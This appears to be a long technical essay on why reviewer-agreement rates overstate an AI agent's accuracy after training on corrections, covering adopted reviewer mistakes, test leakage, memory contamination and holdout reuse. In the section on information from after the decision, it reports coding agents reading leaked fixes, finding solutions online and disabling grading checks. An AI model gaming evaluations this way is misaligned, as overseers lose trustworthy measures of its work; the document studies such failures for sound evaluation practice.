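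Engineers fine-tune the system on the 80 disagreements, with the reviewer's version as the target, then run the new version on the same 1,000 cases. If it has learned every correction and changed nothing else, its agreement rate with the reviewer is 100%. It no longer makes the 60 errors that the reviewer caught. But it now gives the reviewer's wrong answer in 20 cases that it used to get right, and it still makes the 40 errors that the reviewer missed. Accuracy is therefore 94%, and the reviewer accepts all 60 remaining errors.

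Replaying old cases is a poor test, so the engineers use fresh cases that arose after they finalized the new version and couldn't have influenced it. Suppose that 1,000 fresh cases have the same mix of difficulties as the old ones, and that half of each kind of correction carries over to them. The system now avoids 30 of the 60 errors that the reviewer would have caught. It also gives the reviewer's wrong answer in 10 of the 20 cases where the reviewer would have overturned a right one.

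| | First version | Trained version, same cases | Trained version, fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer catches | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Errors the reviewer accepts | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Right answers the reviewer overturns | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Agreement | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% | 92% |

On fresh cases, disagreements fall from 80 to 40, but errors fall only from 100 to 80. The reviewer used to catch 60 of 100 errors and now catches 30 of 80. The reviewer hasn't changed, but the training removed only errors that this reviewer can see, so a larger share of the remaining errors gets through.

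The same result can be written as a formula. Let a be the number of errors that the reviewer would catch and b the number of right answers that the reviewer would overturn. Let r and s be the shares of each that carry over to fresh cases. Then:

- the number of agreements rises by ra + sb
- the number of right decisions changes by ra − sb

The number of agreements rises by 2sb more than the number of right decisions, because each of the reviewer's mistakes that the system adopts removes a disagreement and adds an error. In the example, r and s are both one half, so agreements rise by 40 and right decisions by 20.

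The example also contains a genuine argument for autonomy. With the reviewer in place, the first version results in 40 missed errors and 20 mistaken overturns per 1,000 decisions, and the trained version in 50 and 10, so 60 wrong decisions take effect either way. Without the reviewer, the first version would produce 100 wrong decisions and the trained version 80. Ending the reviews would therefore have added 40 wrong decisions before the training but would add only 20 after it.

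As long as future cases resemble past ones, ending review will change at most 4% of decisions, the share this reviewer now changes. An organisation that was content with 60 wrong decisions per 1,000 might reasonably accept 80. High agreement therefore limits the effect of removing this reviewer, but it doesn't show that the system makes few errors or that those errors are harmless.

### Changing the assumptions

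These results depend on the reviewer and on what the system learns. In each row below, the system starts with 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the figures are for new cases before and after training. Half of each kind of correction carries over to new cases unless noted otherwise.

| Assumption | Agreement | Accuracy | Errors the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 92% → 96% | 90% → 92% | 60% → 38% |
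| The reviewer is never wrong | 90% → 95% | 90% → 95% | 100% → 100% |
| The reviewer misses 40 errors but never overturns a right answer | 94% → 97% | 90% → 93% | 60% → 43% |
| The reviewer catches only 20 errors and overturns 20 right answers | 96% → 98% | 90% → 90% | 20% → 10% |
| Training also fixes half of the errors the reviewer missed | 92% → 96% | 90% → 94% | 60% → 50% |
| Training fixes half of all errors, and the system adopts none of the reviewer's mistakes | 92% → 95% | 90% → 95% | 60% → 60% |

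Apart from the replay problem, the argument depends on the reviewer making mistakes. If the reviewer were never wrong, agreement would equal accuracy both before and after training. The replay would still mislead, because it would show 100% when fresh cases show 95%, but the rate on fresh cases would be the number the manager needs.

The careless reviewer in the fourth row produces the worst result. Disagreements halve but accuracy does not improve, because the system learns as many of the reviewer's mistakes as it corrects of its own. This reviewer also starts with the highest agreement rate in the table.

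The last row describes what engineers hope for. The system learns the policy behind the corrections, so it also stops making errors that the reviewer never noticed. The reviewer's occasional slips follow no pattern, so the system doesn't learn them. In this case, training on disagreements doesn't make the agreement rate less useful as evidence. But the original example and the fifth row both end at 96% agreement with different accuracies, so the manager can't tell from the rate which kind of learning took place.

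### Four ways agreement can rise

#### Real improvement

There is good evidence that fine-tuning on human judgments can carry over to new situations. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people in the United States to decide ten situations in which following a policy strictly might be unreasonable. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, but a customer's shirt arrived torn. 72.7% of participants would process the return, while most of the language models refused nearly every time. In another, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and sets a limit of $10, but the cheapest bag costs $10.01. Over 92% of participants would buy it.

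The researchers varied the seriousness of each exception over six levels and compared the share of people who refused it with the share of a model's answers that did. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average gap was 42.6 percentage points. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 50 human answers to a single situation, including the people's explanations. The gap fell to 15.9 points on the situation each copy had trained on and to 23.6 points on the nine others, so roughly 70% of the improvement carried over to new situations. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on all 303 explained answers to a situation, the gap fell from 37.4 points to 21.9 on familiar situations and 15.8 on new ones.

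A model could shrink the gap just by refusing less often. To check this, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the levels of seriousness and found that the models matched people far better when the levels were in their true order, so the models had learned which exceptions people mind more. GPT-4o learned much less from bare yes-or-no answers than from explanations, and was left with a gap of 29.3 points, although Gemini did slightly better with the bare answers. Some models may therefore learn very little from a review log that stores only "approved" and "rejected".

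The study measures how close a model is to a population, whereas an agreement rate measures how often it makes the same decision as a person. A model that processed 72.7% of torn-shirt returns at random would match the participants' overall rate exactly, but it would agree with a randomly chosen participant only about 60% of the time. A model that always processed the return would agree 73% of the time.

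The study also has no independent right answer. The written policy requires staff to refuse the torn shirt. The fine-tuned model has improved if the company wants its staff to use discretion, but it has learned to break the policy if the company's lawyers insist on following it. Its agreement with people rises in either case. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that following policy strictly may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences.

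#### Repetition of cases already trained on

The replay in the invented example is an extreme case of repetition. In practice, an organisation rarely tests on exactly the cases it trained on, but the two sets may still overlap because the same customer writes twice or a hundred customers complain about the same broken lamp. Reworded copies are much harder to find than exact ones, which are easy to find by comparing texts.

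In *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution*, Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing on familiar cases can overstate a system's improvement. At Amazon Web Services, they improved a forecasting system by having a language model study its errors and rewrite its written instructions, without changing any model's parameters. The gains were two to three times as large on cases the process had consulted as on a set it never used for any decision. But when they repeated the procedure for shorter forecasts, the gains on the two sets were almost the same. At SF Express, the gap between the parcels that had guided the rule changes and the holdout was wider than in either case.

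Repeated cases do not always distort the agreement rate. If most future refunds will concern the same broken lamp, an agent that handles it well is useful, and ordinary traffic gives the right average. That average can still hide poor performance on other refunds. Suppose 70% of new refunds closely resemble ones the agent was trained on, and the clerk lets 99% of those decisions stand but only 89% of the rest. Overall agreement is 96%, but the clerk corrects about one in nine decisions on unfamiliar refunds. If the agent worked alone, no one would correct them.

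#### Adoption of the reviewer's mistakes

When a system learns a reviewer's mistake, the log shows one fewer disagreement and nobody sees the new error. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied a medical version of this process in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. A model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care and the patient dies, so the prediction looks correct in the hospital's data. Retraining the model on those data reinforces the error. The model can get worse while its performance, measured against the recorded outcomes, looks stable or even improves.

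Adam and colleagues simulated this with hospital records, training a model on the earliest years, updating it on each later year and testing it on the year after. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which nobody checks the model and every false alarm becomes the recorded outcome, but they also tried versions in which only some false alarms did. Correcting half of the false alarms at random slowed the decline more than halving them with a stricter threshold, which is encouraging for human review. But reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors repeatedly, and a consistent mistake is easier for a model to learn than a random one.

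Evidence from a hospital suggests that the damage can build up slowly. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a system that warns of deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, and used the results to simulate retraining. In the simulations, contaminated records lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses added up over time. The contamination came mainly from correct warnings that looked false because doctors had prevented the deterioration, not from reviewers' mistakes. The study is therefore better evidence of how contamination builds up than of how quickly a system adopts those mistakes.

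The danger is greatest when the reviewers are less accurate than the system. Huang and colleagues compared three sources of judgments on 24,000 search-result pages with labels calibrated by experts. Outsourced reviewers were right 78.3% of the time, several rounds of human review 83.0%, and the AI system 84.2%. If Kuaishou trained the system to reproduce every outsourced verdict, agreement would reach 100% and accuracy would fall by almost 6 points. In the company's own training data, experienced assessors settled disagreements between annotators.

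Training a model on a reviewer's labels does not guarantee that the reviewer will agree with it more often. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) describes an experiment in which students labelled tweets with the help of suggested labels. For some students, the model that made the suggestions kept learning from the student's own labels. After 40 labels, each of these students' models differed from the original on ten or more predictions. But one student accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, and the student whose model had changed least accepted the most. A system that learns a reviewer's mistakes may therefore gain agreement, but not always, and a system can also gain agreement by making its wrong answers more persuasive.

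#### A change in which cases reach the reviewer

The agreement rate can also rise without any change in how the agent decides a given case. Suppose the clerk reviews 1,000 refunds and corrects 80, and 50 of those corrections fall among the 200 hardest. Trained on these corrections, the agent learns to hand such refunds to a specialist. The clerk now sees the other 800 and corrects 30, so agreement rises from 92% to about 96%. This division of labor is sensible if the specialist keeps the hard refunds, but the 96% is misleading if the manager uses it to justify letting the agent decide all 1,000.

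Conversely, a more confident agent may send fewer refunds for review, leaving the clerk no chance to disagree with the rest. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) examines this effect in models that predict laboratory test results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. A skipped test yields no result, so nobody can score the prediction that led the doctor to skip it. In a simulated deployment, observed performance differed from actual performance. The paper proposes overriding the model's advice at random in some cases, then weighting those cases to stand in for the ones without results. In the shop, the clerk could review a random tenth of the refunds that the agent considers safe and count each one ten times.

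### A gap in the published evidence

To find out which of these changes dominates in real systems, researchers would have to measure how often reviewers agree with the system and how often independent checks find it correct, both before and after training on review records. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

In Airbnb's pilot, Zhao and colleagues trained on the earlier 90% of the annotated cases and tested on the latest 10%. Adoption rose by 4.5%. The score for factual accuracy and adherence to policy also rose, from 0.851 to 0.882, which points to real improvement. However, support staff judged the accuracy too, so a mistaken belief common among them would have affected the training data, the adoption rate and the accuracy score.

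In a smaller experiment in the same pilot, the company trained only on the replies that staff clearly preferred. An automated helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation correctness, which measures how far the model's cited sources overlap with those a person cited, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. The company then kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted. Helpfulness fell back to 0.718, and citation correctness rose to 0.137, above its starting value. Whether staff were willing to send a reply to a customer was a better guide to sourcing here than whether they preferred it.

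Each of the other studies covers only half of the comparison. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues measured closeness to human judgment, with no right answer to check against. Huang and colleagues measured performance against trusted labels but did not report how often reviewers accepted the system's decisions before and after training. The conclusion that agreement becomes weaker evidence therefore rests on the arithmetic and on separate evidence for each step. The size of the effect in a typical deployment is unknown.

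### What 96% means before and after training

The arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two systems both reach 96% agreement with the reviewer from the invented example. One has never trained on this reviewer's records, and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors and overturns 2.2% of its right answers, as with the first version. The formula e = (1 − f − A) / (d − f) then gives an error rate of 3.1%. The other is the trained version, which has an error rate of 8%, more than twice as high.

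Suppose a manager measured the reviewer's catch rate before the training, as statisticians recommend for imperfect tests, and still used it afterwards. The manager would estimate an error rate of 3.1% when the true rate is 8%. Even the cautious upper limit, (1 − A) / d, would be 6.7%, which is also too low. With the current catch rate of 37.5%, the limit is 10.7%, which is above the true rate. An organisation that measures its reviewers' catch rate therefore has to repeat the measurement after each round of training.

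Premise 4 is therefore conditionally true. Agreement becomes weaker evidence when training removes a larger share of the errors the reviewer catches than of the errors the reviewer misses, or when the system learns the reviewer's mistakes. Training on disagreements makes the first likely, because the missed errors are not among the training examples. This can be avoided only if the reviewer makes no mistakes or the system generalises unusually well.

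### Testing each case before training on it

An engineer could object that the 96% is a fair result. The clerk judged every refund in the latest window before the agent could learn from it, so no test case influenced the version being tested. If the shop always works in this order, each new rate is also fair, however much training came before.

The procedure has a long history in statistics. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called it the prequential approach, a contraction of "predictive" and "sequential". The lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* set out the steps:

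1. Use all the outcomes so far to forecast the next one.
2. Observe that outcome and compare it with the forecast.
3. Add the outcome to the data and repeat.
4. At the end, judge the whole series of forecasts against the whole series of outcomes.

Dawid's rule of "no peeping" requires each forecast to be made before its outcome is known, which keeps the assessment unbiased. *Prequential Analysis*, a NIPS tutorial abstract, compares this with cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into parts and test a model on each part after training it on the others. Cross-validation allows two cases to each help predict the other, while the prequential approach uses only earlier cases to predict later ones.

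Researchers who work on data streams, meaning data that keep arriving, call the method test-then-train. According to Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, it is the most common way to evaluate such systems in practice. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, define the error after i cases as:

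P(i) = (1/i) Σ L(y_k, ŷ_k)

Here ŷ_k is the system's answer to case k, y_k is the recorded answer, and L is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When the recorded answer is the reviewer's decision, P(i) is the correction rate.

This average tends to overstate the current error rate, because it includes the mistakes of early versions that had little training. The refund clerk made 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2 corrections in five successive windows of 50 refunds, which is 11.6% overall but 4% in the latest window. Gama and colleagues recommend giving recent cases more weight or counting only a recent window. But a short window again gives a small sample, which makes the estimate less precise. By the conservative bound they use, an estimate needs 18,444 cases to be within one percentage point of the true average with 95% probability.

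The method also works when fine-tuning happens in batches. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, describes a variant for answers that arrive late. The system stores cases until their answers are known, then uses each batch for testing before training on it. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes leaving a gap between the training and test periods to make them more independent. A shop could do the same by skipping a week, so that fewer test cases are follow-ups to complaints in the training data.

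The objection is therefore right that test-then-train gives a valid estimate of how often this reviewer agrees with the version under test, on the cases that reached the reviewer. It also rules out the 100% replay. An organisation that follows it can truthfully say that agreement rose.

Correctness may not have risen as much. In the invented example, the 96% agreement on fresh cases is already a test-then-train result, and accuracy on those cases is 92%. Gama and colleagues prove that, for suitable learning methods and a stream whose patterns never change, the error converges to the Bayes error, the lowest any system could achieve with the available information. But that error is measured against the recorded answers. If those are the reviewer's decisions, unlimited data and perfect testing lead to a system that predicts the reviewer as well as possible. In the example, such a system could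 agree with the reviewer 100% of the time and still make 60 errors in every 1,000 decisions.

The estimate also excludes cases without a review, because Gama and colleagues' formula includes only cases whose answers are known. Test-then-train therefore does not solve the selective labels problem.

The result also applies only to the version that produced it. Dawid's weak prequential principle states that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts actually made for the outcomes that occurred. By that standard, the shop has evidence about the agent that handled the latest 50 refunds. If engineers fine-tune that agent on the 2 new corrections and promote it, the promoted version will be untested. The change may be harmless, but Huang and colleagues found that an update can help with some cases and hurt with others. They fine-tuned a grading model on reviewed feedback for three rounds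 and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops with missed cases and false alarms. F1 rose from 0.7814 to 0.7957 on newly collected pages but fell from 0.7862 to 0.7786 on a fixed set of older pages, a loss that a test on current traffic alone would have missed.

The shop can avoid that problem by promoting the exact version it tested and leaving it unchanged. But test-then-train needs a recorded answer for each new case, and the clerk supplied those answers. Once the agent issues refunds without review, the clerk stops recording answers, and the shop can no longer use this method to tell whether the agent is getting worse.

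## Test cases that leak into training

Even if a shop tests its agent on each refund before training on it, the agent may already have seen the answer, because the same refund can come up more than once. For example, a customer complains about a broken lamp on Monday, and the clerk settles on $35. The shop trains the agent on that decision on Wednesday. On Thursday the customer writes again about the same lamp, and the agent proposes $35. The log records this as agreement on a new case, although the agent had already trained on the answer. This is test-set leakage, in which a system receives information about the test cases before it is tested on them.

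### Leakage and legitimate learning

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that exposure to past cases becomes contamination when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the ability claimed. Exposure alone can't be the fault, because an agent that carried nothing over from past cases would be useless. The shop claims that its agent will decide future refunds well, so the practical test is whether the agent's score would hold on cases with no link to those it has seen. If the clerk's corrections taught the agent to raise credits for loyal customers after repeated failures, it should do as well on an unfamiliar customer's kettle case as on the lamp case, but it won't if they taught it only that this customer gets $35.

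In an experiment in *CoEval* (2026), which describes a tool for ranking language models, fine-tuning produced both real learning and memorisation. Before any fine-tuning, a very small model answered 62.5% of 200 published science questions correctly, and 53% of 100 newly generated ones. The researchers then fine-tuned it until it had memorised the published set. It scored 100% on those questions and 74% on the new ones. The rise from 53% to 74% is real learning. Memorisation accounts for roughly 16 points of the remaining 26-point gap between the two sets, because the original model already did about 10 points better on the published questions. This memorisation was enough to rank the small model above OpenAI's far more capable GPT-4o mini on the published set.

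Leakage also differs from holdout reuse, where nobody trains on the test cases but engineers keep consulting the results.

### Several records of one case

The most obvious form of leakage is a replay, which tests a system on cases it trained on. The hypothetical system with 1,000 decisions reached 100% agreement this way. Most engineers would notice a replay, but links between records that look different are easier to miss. One broken lamp can produce a complaint, a partial refund, an appeal and a final credit, each with its own record. A single document can supply dozens of questions, and a code repository can supply hundreds of related changes. If a random split puts some of these records in the training set and others in the test set, the agent has already seen much of the test material.

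*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a study in which researchers claimed that a model could predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but the training and test sets contained different images of the same patients.

The usual remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all the records of one person, document or incident together in either the training set or the evaluation set. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one for legal questions. The developers grouped 2,122 questions by the legal source they cited and assigned each group to training or evaluation. Splitting by document also meant discarding 989 pairs of questions and passages, a loss the developers considered acceptable.

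### Splitting by record and by customer

Suppose the shop has 1,000 review records, four from each of 250 customers, and wants to hold out 200 records for testing. After training, the agent matches the clerk on 95% of refunds for customers who appear in the training data and 80% for other customers.

If an engineer holds out 200 records at random, almost every customer in the holdout also appears in the training data. For any held-out record, the chance that the same customer's other three records were also held out is below 1%. If the engineer instead draws 50 customers and holds out all their records, no customer appears in both sets.

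| Split | Test records from customers in the training data | Agreement with the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| By record | about 198 of 200 | 95% |
| By customer | 0 of 200 | 80% |

The agent is equally good in both rows, but with a 10% ceiling on corrections, it would pass an autonomy gate under the first split and fail badly under the second.

Grouping by customer can still leave leaks. If a hundred customers received lamps from the same faulty batch, the clerk's answer to one largely determines the answers to the rest. The engineer can group records that share a customer, an order or an incident, including records linked only through other records. Two strangers with the same faulty lamp would then have all their complaints in one group. But a large product recall could put half the log in one group and leave too little for a useful holdout. Nobody has a complete list of the links either, which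 is why Kapoor and Narayanan call the general problem hard.

### Corrections stored in a memory

Test cases can leak even if the model's parameters never change. In the first phase of Weber and Taneja's design, the agent retrieves the clerk's past corrections when a similar request arrives. If a refund request in the test set resembles a stored one, the agent receives the clerk's earlier answer along with the question. A manager who checks only that nobody has retrained the model since the test set was drawn will miss this leak.

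In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a memory helps AI agents on old and new tasks. The agents handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Without a memory, the agent completed 76.4% of tasks. With the simplest memory, which held lessons the agent wrote after one attempt at each task, it completed 77.7% when it returned to the same tasks but only 76.5% of tasks kept out of the memory, so almost all the gain disappeared. A more careful method, in which several models compared attempts and voted on each lesson, reached 86.6% on the old tasks and 85.1% on the new ones, so most of its gain did not depend on having seen the test tasks. The memories tested on new tasks drew on only half as many tasks, so part of that 1.5-point drop may come from having fewer lessons.

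In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote lessons from their failures without being told what had gone wrong. The lessons helped on some of the failed tasks but rarely on unseen ones. Even when the researchers kept only lessons that people had verified, scores on unseen tasks ended no higher than without memory in four of five set-ups. The correct lessons were tied to particular steps of the original task. Learning from successful attempts carried over much better, which is a reason for a shop to store approvals as well as disagreements. A clerk's correction also contains a better answer, which those agents never received.

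By contrast, in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from 16 failed tasks raised success by 9 to 17 points on 86 tasks the researchers had set aside beforehand. The gain appeared only where the new tasks still contained the kind of failure the lessons addressed. Whether a memory has taught an agent something general therefore has to be checked for each memory, on tasks that weren't used to build it.

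An agent may also add to its memory during the test. In *EvoWeave* (2026), agents work through test tasks in a fixed order and can use their notes from earlier ones. No agent attempts a task twice, and the official scores never enter the memory. This applies test-then-train to memory. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), on agents that enter data-science competitions, also accepts experience gathered in time order as legitimate. It notes that if a competition is excluded from memory only by name, later editions of the same series can remain. The shop would make that mistake if it removed a test refund from the memory by case number but left in the customer's appeal.

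### Guidelines written from the test cases

Written instructions can also leak test answers. Suppose the shop's managers study 40 disputed refunds, agree on a rule about broken lamps and add it to the agent's instructions. If those 40 refunds are in the holdout, the agent now has guidance tailored to them, even though it was never trained on them. If the managers also give the rule to the people who judge the test, the agent and the judges will agree more often whether or not the rule is sensible. SF Express had this problem with the recent parcels that guided its rule changes, so its researchers preferred the older holdout.

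*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes possible leaks of hidden rules from a public test of AI agents. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the AI model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. During normal work, its output included an apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A language model classified what counted as a hidden rule. Some of these statements may be informed guesses, since anyone trained in harmony knows the usual ranges, but guessing is a weaker explanation for the increase between versions.

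### Information from after the decision

Old cases bring a further risk because their files can change after the clerk's decision. Suppose the shop tests a new agent in June on refunds from March. The agent looks up an order, as it would in ordinary work, finds the $35 credit that the clerk issued, and proposes $35. A fraud warning that someone added to the account in April would also help it. To test the agent fairly, the engineer has to restore each file to how it was when the clerk decided.

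The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same fault in its own tests of coding agents. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the center used a language model to search its past logs, then had people check each successful case of cheating the model flagged. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, asks agents to fix bugs that programmers have since fixed. OpenAI's o3 twice fetched a later version of the software and read the fix. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, o3 and GPT-5 found solutions online four times in total. These cases made up 0.1% of the SWE-bench logs and 0.3% of the Cybench logs. Both figures are lower bounds, since the search could have missed some cases. CAISI also found that it had left a puzzle's solution in a configuration file that agents could open. When an agent fooled the grading program, for example by disabling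 a check, CAISI counted the case separately because the agent had not obtained the answer.

Leaked answers were more common where agents could search the web freely. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested search agents at the AI company Scale on three well-known question sets. For about 3% of questions, the agents found the question set and its answers on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI review repeats the 15% figure without mentioning that it applies only to the contaminated questions. Even if the figure means 15 percentage points, a fall that size on 3% of questions changes the overall score by less than half a percentage point.

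A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much more leakage on medical questions, which exam-preparation sites copy widely. The researchers tested an agent on six sets of these questions. In the worst affected set, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers in that set were right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% just after. Leakage still inflated overall scores by no more than 4%, since the agent could often have found the answer anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The frequency of leaks is therefore a poor guide to how much they raise the score.

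A private holdout does not protect against leakage if the agent can reach the answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to check for this in every run. The shop would need to examine which files the agent opened in each run.

### A long record in science

Researchers were making these mistakes well before AI agents existed. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 reviews of errors in research that used machine learning. The errors affected 329 papers across 17 fields, and leakage appeared in every field. They present their count as a lower bound because fields describe these errors in different terms, which made it hard to search systematically. They also re-examined studies that predict civil wars. When they corrected the leakage, every claim that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to hold up.

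The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), revised the count to 294 papers. By May 2024, a running list on the *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. That month, 19 researchers led by Kapoor and Narayanan published 32 recommended practices (Lyon, 2024, *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*). The two had already proposed that researchers explain in writing why their results don't depend on leakage, since readers could not have spotted any of the civil-war errors from the papers alone.

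### Detection methods and their blind spots

#### Time splits

In a time split, engineers train a system on records from before a certain date and test it on later ones. *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for searching scientific papers, uses papers published up to September 2025 for training and papers from January to May 2026 for testing. In pilot experiments, splits that ignored dates gave substantially higher scores.

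A time split doesn't separate the records of a customer who complains in both periods, so the shop would also need a grouped split, testing on later refunds from customers with no earlier record. Dates can also mislead because a web page with an old date may contain newer material. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) proposes grading such pages from 0 (nothing useful has leaked) to 4 (the page reveals the answer).

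Comparing systems trained before and after a test appeared is even less reliable, because newer systems also tend to be better. Xiao and Cheng (2026) made this comparison using data on 69 models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. On one set of mathematics questions, exposure appeared to raise or lower scores depending on how they averaged the results.

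#### Searches for near-duplicates

Software that compares wording misses most cases that pose the same problem in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of an open model, Olmo 3, for such duplicates of programming problems. In one benchmark, every test problem had at least one duplicate. None of the filters that AI developers commonly use removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates on its own.

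Searching by meaning works better. The software turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for lists that are close together. But only 60% to 85% of the closest pairs were true duplicates, so someone still has to judge each pair. Among the legal questions, for example, a search flagged pairs about successive customs orders, but the developers kept them because they were separate questions with nearly identical wording. Two complaints about broken lamps could likewise describe one incident or two.

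#### Rewritten cases

An agent that does better on an old case than on a reworded version may have memorised the original. Xiao and Cheng tested this idea on 74 models that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions. They calculated the difference between each model's scores on original and reworded questions, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. Models trained on the test questions did 18.7 points better on the originals. Two models trained only on the legitimate training questions showed no advantage.

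This method needs a clean model. On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions, because the rewording had made the questions harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two coding agents lost 13 and 16 points when researchers changed details of 89 familiar tasks. Epoch AI describes the original tasks as written from scratch, which limits leakage, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* attributes the drops to over-optimisation for that type of task. The changed tasks may also have been harder, which can't be ruled out without a clean agent for comparison.

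Rewording test cases does not reveal a leak when the system trained on reworded copies. In Xiao and Cheng's comparison, models trained this way appeared uncontaminated. Only newly generated questions revealed the contamination, with a gap of 33 points. An engineer who expands a small set of corrections with paraphrases would create the same problem.

Xiao and Cheng's main finding is more reassuring. Original and reworded questions ranked 47 public models almost identically, because leakage had raised most scores by similar amounts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found an exception in a newer model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which could write out many test questions with their answers. When the researchers marked every such question wrong, the model fell from first of four to last. That penalty is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions unaided. Even when rankings are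 stable, leakage can raise an unsafe system's score enough to pass an autonomy gate, because the gate compares that score with a fixed threshold, not with other systems' scores.

#### Fresh cases

The most direct check is to compare performance on familiar and fresh cases. A gap suggests leakage, unless the fresh cases are harder or come from a busier season. If the previous version of the agent shows the same gap, the cause is probably a difference between the cases rather than leakage.

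The lack of a gap between seen and unseen cases is also ambiguous. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark of story-based reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half, but it did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles. The model had improved at that benchmark's kind of problem without clearly improving at reasoning in general. The puzzles are weak evidence about general reasoning, though, because the model scored close to chance on them throughout. A gain limited to the shop's own kind of refund may be all the shop needs, as long as the manager doesn't cite it as evidence that the model can handle a new line of business, such as insurance.

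### When the work repeats itself

The shop's manager could object that much refund work is repetitive, so success on familiar cases is useful. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition allows for this, because it does not count links between training and test cases as leakage if the cases the claim covers have the same links to the training cases.

The objection is right about repeated cases, but a random split still overestimates agreement. If 30% of next month's refunds in the worked example come from customers in the training data, expected agreement is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80%, or 84.5%. Splitting by record gave 95% because nearly all its test cases came from customers in the training data, and splitting by customer gave 80% because none did, so neither figure is a good estimate for next month.

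The shop should therefore report the two rates separately, along with the share of familiar cases, so that the manager can recalculate expected agreement when the mix changes. If a sale brings in many new customers and only 10% of refunds are familiar, expected agreement falls to 81.5%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The engineer has to decide what counts as familiar before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to move awkward cases between the groups.

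Separate rates need more data. If 35 of the latest 50 refunds come from new customers and the clerk corrects none of them, the true correction rate for new customers could still be as high as about 8%. If the clerk rarely corrects familiar cases, that shows only that the agent repeats the clerk's earlier decisions, including any mistakes. If those decisions were sound, the shop could let the agent pay familiar refunds on its own and send the rest to the clerk, provided its software can distinguish the two when a complaint arrives.

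## Reusing the same holdout: what adaptive data analysis shows

A holdout can give inflated scores even if nobody trains the system on any of its cases. Suppose the refund shop sets aside 400 refunds that share no customer, order or incident with the training data, and stores the clerk's decisions where the agent can't read them. An engineer tests successive versions of the agent on these refunds, and uses each score to decide which version to keep and what to change next. This is not leakage, because the agent never sees the answers. But the engineer learns a little about those 400 refunds from each score, and after many tests the version they keep may do better on these refunds than on new ones.

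### Choosing the best of 20 versions

Part of the problem arises even without feedback. Suppose the engineer prepares 20 versions in advance, and the clerk would agree with each of them on exactly 90% of future refunds. On 400 refunds, their scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will score about 92.8%, but the clerk will still agree with it on only 90% of refunds after the shop deploys it.

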